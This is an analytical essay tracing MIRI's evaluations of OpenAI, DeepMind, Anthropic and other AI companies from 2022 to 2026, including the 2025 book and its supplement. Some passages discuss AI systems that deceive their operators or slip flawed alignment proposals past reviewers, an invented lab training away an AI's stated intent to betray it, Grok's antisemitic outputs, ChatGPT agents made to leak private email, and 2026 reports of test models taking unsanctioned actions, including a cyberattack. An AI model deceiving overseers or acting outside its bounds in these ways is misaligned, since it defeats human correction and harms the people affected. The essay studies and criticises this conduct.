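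None of these was the official plan of a frontier company. Most came from individual researchers who worked at universities or nonprofits or on their own. Owen Cotton-Barratt, for example, proposed making AI truthful, and Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into narrow services. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had a startup, through which they hoped to sell alignment methods for limited systems such as image classifiers and then improve those methods. Richard Ngo worked at OpenAI and Rohin Shah at DeepMind, but Soares did not discuss either company's strategy. He used their names only for what he called a "fairly straw version" of someone with their technical intuitions, who trains a system while watching for bad goals and hopes for the best.

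Soares's objection to Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) shows how he applied the test. In ELK, developers train a second system alongside the main AI to report what the AI knows, including any thought of deceiving them, so that they can train the deception away. Soares answered that the AI's new abilities might not come from training, much as people got their technology from culture and not from their genes, and further training might then fail to correct the AI in time. The AI might also invent concepts that the reporting system cannot read. A reporting system that did keep up would itself be a powerful AI, and developers would need some way to keep it honest. A researcher working on ELK replied that this amounted to saying ELK might be unsolvable, and was too vague to explain why, but allowed that Soares could reasonably find the hopes for ELK too vague as well.

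Soares counted at least nine approaches that assumed the problem away or tried to get around it, and two that might make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved it. He thought one or two others might help with the problem itself, along with about three that MIRI supported. He said MIRI's own projects did best because MIRI funds, or offers to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thinks would help. He was not optimistic about those projects either, and expected them to need a century at the pace of the previous decade.

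Soares warned readers that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals. He had invented most of the dialogues with the researchers himself, and had not asked most of them for comments because earlier attempts to get comments had delayed publication. Cotton-Barratt replied that he and his coauthors had never intended truthful AI to solve the hard part of alignment, so Soares had faulted at least one plan for not doing something it was not meant to do. They hoped truthful AI would leave society better able to deal with such problems and bring talented people into the field. Cotton-Barratt agreed that more people should work on the central problems, but he could not yet see them clearly and thought that working on them too early might be wasted effort. Michael Cohen complained that his own work had been left out. He had designed an agent that, under certain assumptions, provably would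 not try to kill everyone, and he said that almost nobody in the effective altruism community discussed it.

The post is about alignment mindset and relies almost entirely on technical argument, so anyone who does not expect a sharp left turn has little reason to accept its grades. One exception is Soares's response to Andrew Critch's hope that the leading AI teams could agree not to race or cut corners on safety. Soares said that this chance was gone by late 2015, but he cited only his "proximity to the current politics between the current orgs", which readers cannot check.

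### OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in late 2022

Near the end of the year, Bensinger (2022) wrote up one of Yudkowsky's points in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. Yudkowsky and Soares praised OpenAI for publishing its alignment plan, although they disagreed with the plan, which was a version of using fairly unaligned AI to align AI. They argued that writing a plan makes a project put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can find inconsistencies and see what to change when they learn something new. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a plan, even a secret one.

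Bensinger had not shown a draft to any of the three companies, and he hoped the impression was wrong. Soares made the milder guess that various people at Anthropic and DeepMind had their own plans but the organisations had not agreed on one. The post does not discuss closure, opsec or command. It bases its praise for OpenAI on a document and its criticism of Anthropic and DeepMind on private impressions.

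Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, thanked the MIRI staff in the comments and asked for more critiques. He linked to a longer explanation of his optimism but did not expect it to persuade most people there. Another reader asked what MIRI's own plan was. Bensinger said MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment, but he thought a plan was crucial mainly for those trying to build AGI. He recommended that they aim for whichever pivotal act is easiest to align. One commenter objected that a pivotal act takes very good judgment, and that people who push AI capabilities forward have generally shown bad judgment by doing so. MIRI did not think these companies met the 2017 criteria, which supports this objection.

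On 7 December 2022, *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (Bensinger and Soares, 2022) reported Soares's view that OpenAI "isn't close to operational adequacy", as defined by the six dimensions, and that the same was true of DeepMind, Anthropic and others. This is the clearest restatement of the 2017 judgment, and extends it to Anthropic, which did not exist in 2017.

Soares suspected that OpenAI was much better than Facebook AI Research and Google Brain at keeping research private and at operational security. He thought it was about level with DeepMind and perhaps slightly behind Anthropic, which published less. He found these things hard to judge from outside, and worried that he heard more about OpenAI's efforts than DeepMind's because he spent more time in the San Francisco Bay Area. He liked much of OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, and took it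 as a better sign about the company's culture than Yudkowsky did. He was glad that Holden Karnofsky and Helen Toner, both from the effective altruism community, had served on its board. He also thought that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were making a much clearer effort on alignment than the other laboratories, though he considered little of the work "real".

These remarks touch on every dimension except resources, and they draw on a document, publishing habits and conversations. But most are favourable. The publication of capabilities research is the only specific failing Soares identified among those that put OpenAI so far below "adequate".

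His main complaint was that OpenAI affected the world almost entirely by bringing AGI closer, which he considered harmful. He thought the same of DeepMind, Facebook AI Research and Google Brain. He wanted all the companies to stop capabilities work, or at least stop publishing it, and argued that any one of them would do good by stopping even if the others continued. This complaint could apply even to a company with excellent security and a wise board. Bensinger was reluctant to rank the companies at all, because he placed them all at the bottom of the logistic success curve and did not want faint praise to encourage anyone to start another.

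### Comments on OpenAI's planning statement

In early 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared a draft of the post "Planning for AGI and beyond" with Soares. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023) includes Soares's remarks beside the draft and the final text, without the draft passages Altman wanted to keep private. Soares added blunter versions of his objections because he thought he might have been too polite the first time.

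Soares agreed with much of what Altman wrote. When Altman said that OpenAI would act as if the risks of AGI were existential, Soares answered "hooray". He also praised the company's cap on investors' returns and its promise to assist other projects instead of racing them late in AGI development. These passages bear on common good commitment, but Soares gave them little weight in his follow-ups. He doubted that the company's culture had absorbed them and thought that OpenAI was on track to get everyone killed. He gave no specific examples of the company's conduct.

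Altman and Soares disagreed most deeply about Altman's plan to release a series of weaker systems and learn from each. The draft said that this would "avoid" situations where developers have only one chance to get things right. Soares replied that the plan would not help with the one-chance situations he expected, and the final text says "minimize" instead. In his follow-up, Soares wrote that no leading company seemed on track to acquire what was missing, and that if OpenAI paused capabilities work, it would have many years of alignment work to catch up on. Altman kept his claim that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, but the published version adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. He also deleted a sentence that referred back to OpenAI's alignment plan, which Soares had said "basically doesn't work" unless the early systems are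 already very aligned.

Altman did not change his statement that access to AGI and its governance should be widely and fairly shared. Soares compared equal access to early AGI to putting a nuclear bomb in every household, which recalls the phrase "AGI in every household" in the 2017 criteria. Altman's statement is too general to show that he wanted AGI in every household, since a company can share access to a system while keeping control of it. Soares also defended working behind closed doors, in line with the 2017 view of closure, and questioned what Altman meant by sharing information about progress.

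Altman responded to the comments with revisions. Soares thought they made room for more points of view without engaging with the arguments enough to change Altman's mind. One reader was still encouraged to see a chief executive asking for such criticism. The exchange is better evidence about Altman's stated beliefs than about OpenAI's practices. MIRI has continued to examine the company's statements in this way. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), written by one author who did not claim to speak for the whole institute, welcomed a later OpenAI page but called its message about the pace of AGI development confusing.

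### The *TIME* article

On 29 March 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME*, that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wrote that OpenAI openly intended to have some future AI do the work of alignment, that simply hearing this should make a sensible person panic, and that DeepMind had no plan at all.

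Yudkowsky based his claim about OpenAI on the company's public statements, but the plan warrants panic only if a system able to do alignment work would already be too dangerous to trust. OpenAI had listed that possibility among the plan's limitations. He gave no source for his claim about DeepMind, which repeats his impression from the year before without the caveats. A reader's list under *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* includes a DeepMind statement dated 7 March 2023, three weeks before the *TIME* article. The statement may not have satisfied Bensinger, who had asked for a plan that a company announces as its own, but Yudkowsky's article did not mention it.

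Both sentences concern alignment mindset, and neither matters much to what Yudkowsky asked for. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite halt to large training runs, with no exceptions, so even a company that met all six of the 2017 criteria would have had to stop. Near the end of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

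### The policies for the UK AI Safety Summit

MIRI made its widest comparison of companies that autumn. Ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain's Technology Secretary had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October. The same day, the government released its own non-binding list of good practices for reference. It suggested, for example, that companies state in advance which risks they will monitor and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow down or pause.

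*AI Safety Policies* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) compared the policies with that list for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Fifteen academics, regulation experts and technical researchers scored each company on 42 practices, giving two points if it met the practice, one if it might and none if it did not, for a maximum of 84. They called their work a rapid review and invited criticism.

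Soares published his own assessment on 31 October in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He had skimmed the policies and filled some gaps with what he knew of the companies. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, contributed a second ranking and short descriptions.

| Company | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Soares | Gray | Gray's description |
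|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% (B) | 1st | Joint 1st | Believes in testing models and scaling responsibly; aspirational about security |
| OpenAI | 74% (C) | 2nd | Joint 1st | Believes in alignment research; decent on security |
| Google DeepMind | 75% (C) | 3rd | 3rd | Believes in scientific progress; takes security seriously |
| Microsoft | 75% (C) | 4th | 4th | Goes along with OpenAI; focused on short-term security |
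| Amazon | 58% (E) | 5th | 5th | Wants to sell products; takes security seriously |
| Meta | 48% (F) | 6th | 6th | Believes in open source; disputes parts of what the government asked |

The three rankings match at the top and the bottom. They differ most on OpenAI. Soares and Gray put it well ahead of DeepMind, while the Cambridge group put it behind DeepMind by about one point out of 84. The Cambridge group deducted points from both companies because neither had yet published a policy on scaling. Gray gave OpenAI credit for candour because it had written that current alignment techniques will not work for superintelligence, since people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. He considered its plan to solve that problem in four years "wildly unrealistic" but liked that it had made a prediction that could turn out wrong.

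Soares at first ranked Microsoft above DeepMind, whose policy he thought was full of corporate platitudes. Gray changed his mind by pointing out that DeepMind discussed the possibility of its AI helping someone build a bioweapon, while Microsoft never mentioned catastrophic risks. He did find DeepMind evasive in places. Asked about monitoring misuse, it described using the logs of AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, to count the benefits to researchers. The published review still says that Microsoft comes closer than DeepMind to at least paying lip service to the right priorities, a remnant of Soares's first opinion.

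The order made little difference to Soares's conclusion. He wrote that no policy met a standard of "basic sanity / minimal adequacy", and in a footnote he gave every company an F, though some a much higher F than others. He judged the policies by whether they implied imposing huge and unnecessary risks on civilisation. This was a different standard from the "adequate" of 2017, and he did not mention the six dimensions.

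Anthropic came first in his ranking mainly because it seemed to take ASL-4 more seriously. ASL-4 is a level of dangerous capability in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. He still thought even the most conscientious companies had the wrong default, because they planned to keep scaling up and gave only vague conditions for stopping. He would have been much less worried if they had promised not to scale unless they really needed to, and had specified what would demonstrate that need. He also asked what would happen if tests showed that the leading companies could not safely continue while small groups were close behind them. He suspected that current methods of building AI would never scale safely to superintelligence, in which case a company that deals with each risk as it appears would eventually face one it could not fix.

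Soares's underlying objection was that any technical work leading toward smarter-than-human AI currently carried an unacceptable risk, and he wanted an indefinite pause. By that standard, no safety policy could pass while the company that wrote it kept building. The F reflects his view of the whole enterprise and would have stayed the same even if Anthropic had doubled its security budget or OpenAI had published its scaling policy on time. Readers who think the risk is manageable will learn more from the rankings.

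The review covers opsec more than any other of the 2017 dimensions. Gray thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had considered safe deployment most seriously, but that neither had security as impressive as Amazon's. He did not know how well Amazon protected its AI teams. On closure, Soares argued that publishing ideas and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) already did more harm than good, and that at some point open release of the most capable models would effectively guarantee extinction. The credit for taking superintelligence seriously is relevant to alignment mindset. Neither man examined who controlled the companies or how large their leads were.

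Gray also recognized that he could learn little from the documents. For example, one company offered at most $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another $20,000, and he could not tell whether the difference mattered. He thought a meaningful evaluation would have to look at track records. Soares wanted governments to set up panels of independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company imposes, since every company will say it is careful enough.

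In the comments on the LessWrong copy, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, readers argued about how much Anthropic had promised. One commenter praised its concrete tests and commitments. Another replied that Anthropic might never have to stop, since it could continue once it had completed a list of security measures and published a definition of ASL-4. A defender answered that the policy was designed this way to give companies a reason to prepare early and so avoid a pause, but accepted that it only promised to define ASL-4 later. The critic and the defender also disagreed about whether companies should have to prove safety before scaling. The critic pointed out that other high-risk industries put the burden of proof on the developer, while the defender worried that proving safety might require the scaling that the rule forbids.

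In the same discussion, Gray also assessed a seventh company, Inflection, whose policy had arrived too late for the review. Inflection planned to build an AI companion for everyone. Gray feared that systems specialised in human psychology would be better at hiding bad behaviour from their operators, and he found nothing in the policy about that danger.

Other observers were more pleased with the exercise. *On the UK Summit* (2023) describes the publication of the policies as "an excellent development" because outsiders could now compare the companies and push for something better. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve companies had published policies for frontier AI by December 2025. It was harder to establish whether companies had kept their word. In its May 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) cited a news report and wrote that some leading laboratories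 appeared not to be honouring voluntary agreements from the summit. It then added a correction saying that it was highly uncertain whether the laboratories had made any specific commitments.

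## The 2024 change of strategy and the 2025 book

During 2023, MIRI moved its main effort from alignment research to persuading governments to stop frontier AI development. By the time Soares gave every company an F that October, MIRI was no longer looking for one that could pass. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the new strategy in January 2024, in MIRI's first strategy update since 2020.

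### Policy ahead of research

Bourgon set out three objectives. The first was policy, meaning work to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The second was communications, which meant sharing MIRI's view of the situation with a broad audience, mainly to support the policy work. The third was research. This still included alignment, but MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding soon enough unless policy gave the field more time. Some of the research would also support policy and communications.

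MIRI had made a larger change of direction once before. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He later decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI began working on alignment around 2003.

MIRI adopted the new order partly because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made it seem more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long AGI would take. The median answer was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6, raised partly by one answer of 52.

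Bourgon's other reason was that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

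None of this shows a government moving toward a halt, and Bourgon did not claim that it did. He wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. A reader with more hope for alignment research could therefore accept everything he reported and still put research first.

In a footnote to the update, Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium and long term, and she wanted more empirical work and more work on safety standards. She also expected to achieve more by influencing decision-makers at the laboratories and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Bourgon did not mention the companies in any of his three objectives.

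The 2017 criteria come up only once in the update, where Bourgon listed *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* last among MIRI's four most central write-ups from 2021 and 2022. He made no claim there about any existing project. The main points he drew from the four pieces were that smarter-than-human AI is probably coming soon, that the world is not ready, and that people understand far too little about how to align it. He added that most of the field works on side issues or assumes the core difficulties away. The update cannot count as a new verdict on OpenAI or DeepMind, because all of these points could be true however good or bad the best company was.

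At the end of 2024, MIRI gave donors an even simpler argument: superintelligence will probably cause a catastrophe if people build it before they are ready, they are nowhere near ready, and so they should not build it. This argument does not depend on how any company is run. MIRI had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, but it did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund the new strategy.

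### Why MIRI chose blunt messages

In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published in May 2024, MIRI's communications manager wrote that the objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent extinction (MIRI, 2024). Politicians normally build coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI feared that this would weaken any serious law until it was useless. It thought legislators would hold out for a strong enough law only if they believed that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

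People had advised the manager to be more diplomatic and to stay within the range of ideas politicians already treat as respectable. MIRI refused. It thought somebody needed to state the message plainly, because many other organisations were taking the diplomatic approach and, it claimed, many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but watered the message down in public. It also thought that audiences were numb to ordinary political talk and knew when someone was manipulating them. MIRI considered its most important reason to be, probably, that its demands were so large that only the full argument could motivate them.

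That last reason is a good one, because a legislator who has heard only that AI might be biased or eliminate jobs has no reason to close every frontier laboratory in the world. The claim about what other organisations' staff believe is harder to assess, because outsiders cannot check private conversations. MIRI accepted that bluntness might get it ignored or uninvited in the short term, and said it was probably making some mistakes. It still wanted to argue with technical audiences, partly because only they could hold its claims to a high standard.

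The new audience is probably another reason MIRI's later texts do not grade companies on the 2017 scale. Explaining which company screens its staff best does little to convince a senator that nobody can build superintelligence safely, and the senator might conclude that the best company should go ahead. Bensinger had already worried in 2022 that faint praise would encourage people to start new laboratories.

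MIRI's more modest request was that companies and governments prepare an "off-switch", meaning the international controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous AI development if they later decided to. By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer thought this was enough. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online supplement to their book that year, they advised against only preserving the option to shut down later, because they thought the situation was already out of hand and might not become much clearer before it was too late. MIRI's technical governance team kept working on such proposals in case governments chose that course anyway.

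### From a global project to a global halt

The demand for a worldwide halt is in tension with the 2017 criteria, in which Yudkowsky had dismissed a single global AGI project as "unrealistic" and warned readers against attempting one. He thought such a project would somehow have to avoid answering to Trump, Putin or the United Nations Security Council. He also feared that if an attempt succeeded, an aligned AGI under the likely command structure would carry a serious risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

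From 2023, MIRI wanted the major governments to act together. In the January 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that it now seemed more possible for humanity to take on "a new megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period". He did not say what this megaproject would do, but his footnotes suggest something other than the global effort to build AGI that a reader of the 2017 document might expect. He reported in them that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to become smarter first, for example by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and these smarter people to work on alignment.

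Soares saw a practical advantage in human enhancement. If governments stop AI development, regulators will eventually have to decide when it is safe to resume, and they may find that very hard to judge. Human enhancement is much less risky and has clearer signs of success, so officials could supervise it without understanding alignment.

The 2017 description had two parts: a well-run project to build AGI, and a world in which nobody else builds it. MIRI adopted the second part as its policy aim but did not endorse the first. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a joint project on another page of the supplement, *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*. They argued that even a joint project would need a ban everywhere else, or it would not have enough time. Once such a ban exists, they saw no benefit in adding the project, because nobody has the technical ability to build AGI safely.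 They also worried about the people who would run it. MIRI therefore changed its view on whether the world can stop, but it still opposes a global project to build AGI.

Bourgon acknowledged changing his mind about stopping AI development. The obstacles to an enforceable international agreement had seemed so obvious that MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI. MIRI changed this judgment for the same two reasons it changed its priorities, which were less hope for technical work and a better public response. These developments address part of what Yudkowsky said in 2021, when he thought nobody could steer a frightened public. Bourgon described how the public and policymakers reacted in 2023 as "pretty reasonable". The plan for human enhancement addresses another of Yudkowsky's objections, that a delay does no good if everybody dies when it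 ends.

Bourgon did not claim that governments had become more trustworthy, and he did not discuss the 2017 warnings about who would command a global project. He also did not say that MIRI wanted a halt because it had examined the companies and found them inadequate. He could have argued that a halt requires less trust than a global AGI project, since controlling computer chips does not give inspectors control of a superintelligence. This seems right, but it does not address another of Yudkowsky's old fears, that officials who learn how powerful AGI could be will want their own country to have it first.

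Yudkowsky and Soares addressed that fear in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, where they wrote that no country would rush ahead if it understood how far everyone is from controlling a superintelligence. Their example was North Korea, which has never fired its nuclear weapons at its enemies because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war. But North Korea built those weapons in defiance of international law, and a treaty on superintelligence has to stop countries from building it. The example helps only with a government that already believes that building superintelligence means dying. Persuading governments of this is the hard part, and a government that finds the technical argument merely plausible might still rather take the risk than let a rival take it.

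There is a stronger case that governments could enforce a halt if they wanted one. An essay in Persuasion that calls for a global moratorium points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines they require. Inspectors would therefore have few places to watch. But this applies to hardware, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that a halt would also have to stop progress in software, which inspectors could not monitor at those companies.

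Bourgon wanted a halt to last until humanity's understanding had changed drastically and people could secure these systems against malicious or careless actors. These conditions resemble two of the 2017 concerns, alignment mindset and opsec, but they now apply to humanity as a whole. He set no condition about who would be in charge when development resumed. The book's supplement has a page on the question "Aligned to whom?", which Yudkowsky and Soares call thorny, but they insist that the world needs a halt whatever the answer. They also do not expect monitoring to last forever, so the question of who is in charge will arise again.

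### The companies' plans in the book and its supplement

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) took the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Little, Brown published that September. It continues the technical argument of *AGI Ruin* that developers grow AI systems without being able to choose the goals those systems end up with. Reviewers disagreed about how well the book proves this, and Lawfare's reviewer called the central thesis unproven.

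According to *Resources for Chapter 11*, the eleventh chapter, which concerns the companies, is called "An Alchemy, Not a Science", and one of its questions is how to rate their readiness to solve the alignment problem for superintelligence. This is much narrower than operational adequacy, so a company could be completely unready by this measure and still have excellent security and a wise board.

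*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* extends Yudkowsky and Soares's criticism to particular plans, starting with the plan of Elon Musk's company, xAI, to make AI that seeks the truth. Their first objection is that nobody can choose exactly what an AI will want. xAI had told its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that changing its instructions did not fix the problem, which lay deeper in the model, and planned to train new versions on cleaner data. Their second objection is that even if Musk got what he wanted, a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything else would have little use for people, because keeping people happy and free is not an efficient way to discover truths.

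Grok's behaviour is good evidence that xAI could not control its system precisely, but weaker evidence about superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI's behaviour while it is weak has little bearing on what it will pursue once it is much smarter. If that is so, people can infer as little about the final system's goals from an embarrassing chatbot as from a polite one.

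They next turned to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wanted AI to be submissive to people and bound by guardrails. They had found little more than a presentation of his plan, and it had so few specifics that they had trouble criticising it. They replied that companies cannot make an AI care about guardrails any more than they can make it care about a wonderful future. They compared this to human appetites, which led our ancestors to healthy meals on the savannah but now lead people to Oreos.

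LeCun had also said in 2023 that companies would not give agency to the current type of AI, because it is so hard to control. Yudkowsky and Soares agreed that it is hard to control but pointed out that companies were giving it agency anyway, and by 2025 many were promoting an "age of agents". LeCun's prediction was wrong, which is a reason not to rely on companies' restraint. But his remark implies that he had a different type of system in mind for his own plan. The complaint that nobody can install guardrails in today's models may therefore not apply to his design, though he had given no details and so little reason to think that he could install them.

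The plan they discussed at most length was to have AI solve alignment. OpenAI had pursued this under the name "superalignment" until the team collapsed amid researchers' concerns about the company's negligence. One of its leading figures moved to Anthropic, and Yudkowsky and Soares thought that some version of the idea was now central to Anthropic's strategy. Their main argument against it is in the book. The supplement adds another, about checking the AI's work:

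- People have made only a little progress in seventy years toward the understanding of intelligence that a solution seems to need, so an AI able to finish the job would have to be very capable.
- A system that capable could also plan strategically and deceive its operators.
- The operators could not tell a correct solution from a mistaken one, or an honest solution from a trap.
- If they did notice a flaw, they could ask for another proposal, and then another. Eventually they would receive one too complicated for them to find the flaw, which does not mean that the flaw is gone.

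The last step describes a real danger in any process that selects for proposals that get past a reviewer, but the argument depends most on the first two steps. If AI can do useful alignment research in small pieces that people can test, before any system is both able and inclined to deceive them, the reviewers have an easier job than the one described. Yudkowsky and Soares think this extremely unlikely. They cite the plans they have just criticised as evidence that the field cannot tell good plans from bad ones even when no AI is trying to fool it, but this will convince only readers who already agree that those plans are poor.

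They also imagined a laboratory whose AI repeatedly says it will eventually betray its operators, at a stage too early in its development for it to think of hiding this. The staff blame "AI alarmists" for contaminating the training data and train the model to stop saying such things. The story is invented, like Yudkowsky's 2022 scene at DeepMind, but it illustrates a specific mistake that a company could make or avoid, which is training away a warning sign without finding out what caused it.

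### Alchemists, banks and train brakes

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the companies to alchemists, who had no theory for predicting which experiments could work. They use the comparison to explain why more money, staff or cooperation would not make the companies ready. In their page on international cooperation, they argue that alchemists working together cannot turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can, even if they all agree on the best plan. This is a good reply to the view that a larger or better-governed project would be enough by itself. It also explains why the 2017 criteria had lost much of their use for MIRI, since a project with perfect secrecy and a virtuous board would still lack the theory it needs.

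The comparison with alchemy has limits. Alchemists failed to make gold because chemical methods cannot do it, whereas Yudkowsky has written that alignment is possible for people with the right textbook. Alchemists also learned to make some useful things without understanding why their methods worked. AI developers have done the same on a far larger scale, so a missing theory does not by itself prove that a practical goal is out of reach. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on the claim that alignment has to work on the first dangerous attempt, which would leave no room for trial and error. Alchemy does not support that claim, since alchemists could try again after a failed batch.

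Frontier AI companies lack the understanding of their products that high-reliability engineers have. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes engineers who know exactly what their product should do in every situation that matters, and what temperatures, loads and attackers it will face. They have a model of how it works, from the tolerances of each component to the performance of the whole, which they check against simulations and physical tests. MIRI's 2017 demand for a "white-boxed" system was similar, and no developer can satisfy it with a frontier model. But engineers can meet this standard partly because they can specify what the product is for. A general AI has no comparable list of situations, so perhaps no project could meet the standard for one. The standard also leaves open how much uncertainty is tolerable in a weaker system whose failures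 people can repair.

The supplement also addresses the suspicion that companies with so many experts must secretly have better plans than the ones they publish. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with the example of bank password rules. According to a well-known 2011 comic, a computer making a thousand guesses a second would need 3 days to find a typical short password full of symbols, but 550 years to find four ordinary words in a row. In 2017 the man who had written the US government's guidelines favouring passwords full of symbols apologised, and the government retracted them. Banks still demanded such passwords in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares mention similar failures in train brake security, locks from well-known manufacturers, and internet-connected devices that ship with easily guessed passwords.

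These examples show that an organisation can employ experts and still do something foolish for years, particularly where the mistake costs it little money, but not how common this is, because the authors picked cases of failure. In each case, somebody already knew the right answer and the institution did not listen, whereas according to the alchemy argument, nobody knows the answer for alignment. Someone who took only the banks and train brakes seriously might reasonably conclude that AI companies need strict rules and outside inspectors. The case for a halt also depends on the alchemy argument, because inspectors cannot enforce good practice that nobody has discovered.

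Another difference is that a bank can recover when its password rules fail. It can lock an account after a few wrong guesses, reverse a fraudulent payment and change the rules later. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this makes the AI case worse, since nobody can reverse an extinction. That follows if they are right about the danger, but the bank example is not evidence that they are.

Yudkowsky and Soares's one example from an AI company's own security record is more direct. In 2025, OpenAI released tools that let ChatGPT agents use people's email, and others quickly found ways to make ChatGPT leak private messages. They conclude that the companies are visibly incompetent at computer security. The leak shows that OpenAI released a product with a serious flaw, but it is weaker evidence about opsec in the 2017 sense, because a company can protect its own code better than its customers' email.

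### Why no company should be allowed to decide

According to *Resources for Chapter 13*, the book concludes that the only real path forward is a long global ban on advanced AI development. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, Yudkowsky and Soares added that governments should not negotiate the ban with the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares would consult people who know how to make chips, build data centres and monitor foreign compliance, but would give the heads of AI companies no veto. They warned that a plan that needs Sam Altman's agreement is probably the wrong one.

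They had two different reasons. First, if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, they expected OpenAI and Microsoft to resist and perhaps replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. Second, if he succeeded, another company or country would build the dangerous system. The first reason is a judgment about command, and it recalls the 2017 requirement that a board must let its technical leaders stop. The second makes the quality of any one company's command much less important, because a company that can stop itself still cannot stop the others.

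The other reason Yudkowsky and Soares gave was that, judging from public reports and private dealings, the executives of the top companies did not seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with. They said they hoped they were wrong. They made a partial exception for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom they called probably the "least bad option" if a government needed a laboratory leader's input. They wrote that he was the only one they had seen consistently keep his word, and that he seemed to have made fewer destructive decisions.

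Yudkowsky and Soares had low confidence in this preference and gave a reason to doubt it. Some founders of rival companies said they had started those companies out of fear of Hassabis, and Yudkowsky and Soares allowed that these founders might know something they did not. Yudkowsky had also given DeepMind better prospects than OpenAI in 2017, but because of what its organisation might become. The 2025 preference is about Hassabis's conduct, and readers cannot examine the private dealings behind it.

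In January 2024, Bourgon cited the chief executives' signatures on the extinction statement as one sign that the public conversation was improving. By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares thought company statements contained a lot of spin and were a poor guide even to what the executives themselves believed. Both views can be right, because a signature can help other people speak openly about a danger without committing the signer to act on it.

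### The companies' calls for restraint in 2026

A year after the book appeared, people inside the companies were making some of the same points. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who has grasped the stakes.

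By then, AI models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world. Fortune's (2026) report on an Anthropic researcher's resignation mentioned a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also quoted a warning that alignment remains unreliable and that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". That description is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares meant by alchemy.

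The calls for restraint support their claim that no single company can end the race. They fit less well with their expectation that company heads would loudly oppose any plan that could work, and with their remark that the companies were ignoring obvious warning signs. How badly they fit depends on what the executives would accept, since a company can ask governments to slow everyone down without agreeing to an indefinite ban on its main business.

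The incidents can also be read as evidence for either MIRI or its critics. The developers failed to keep their systems within bounds, as MIRI would expect, but people noticed and the damage was survivable. Some of Yudkowsky's critics had predicted in 2022 that visible failures would come before any AI could destroy the world, and that developers could learn from them. MIRI holds that such warnings will save nobody unless governments respond by stopping AI development.

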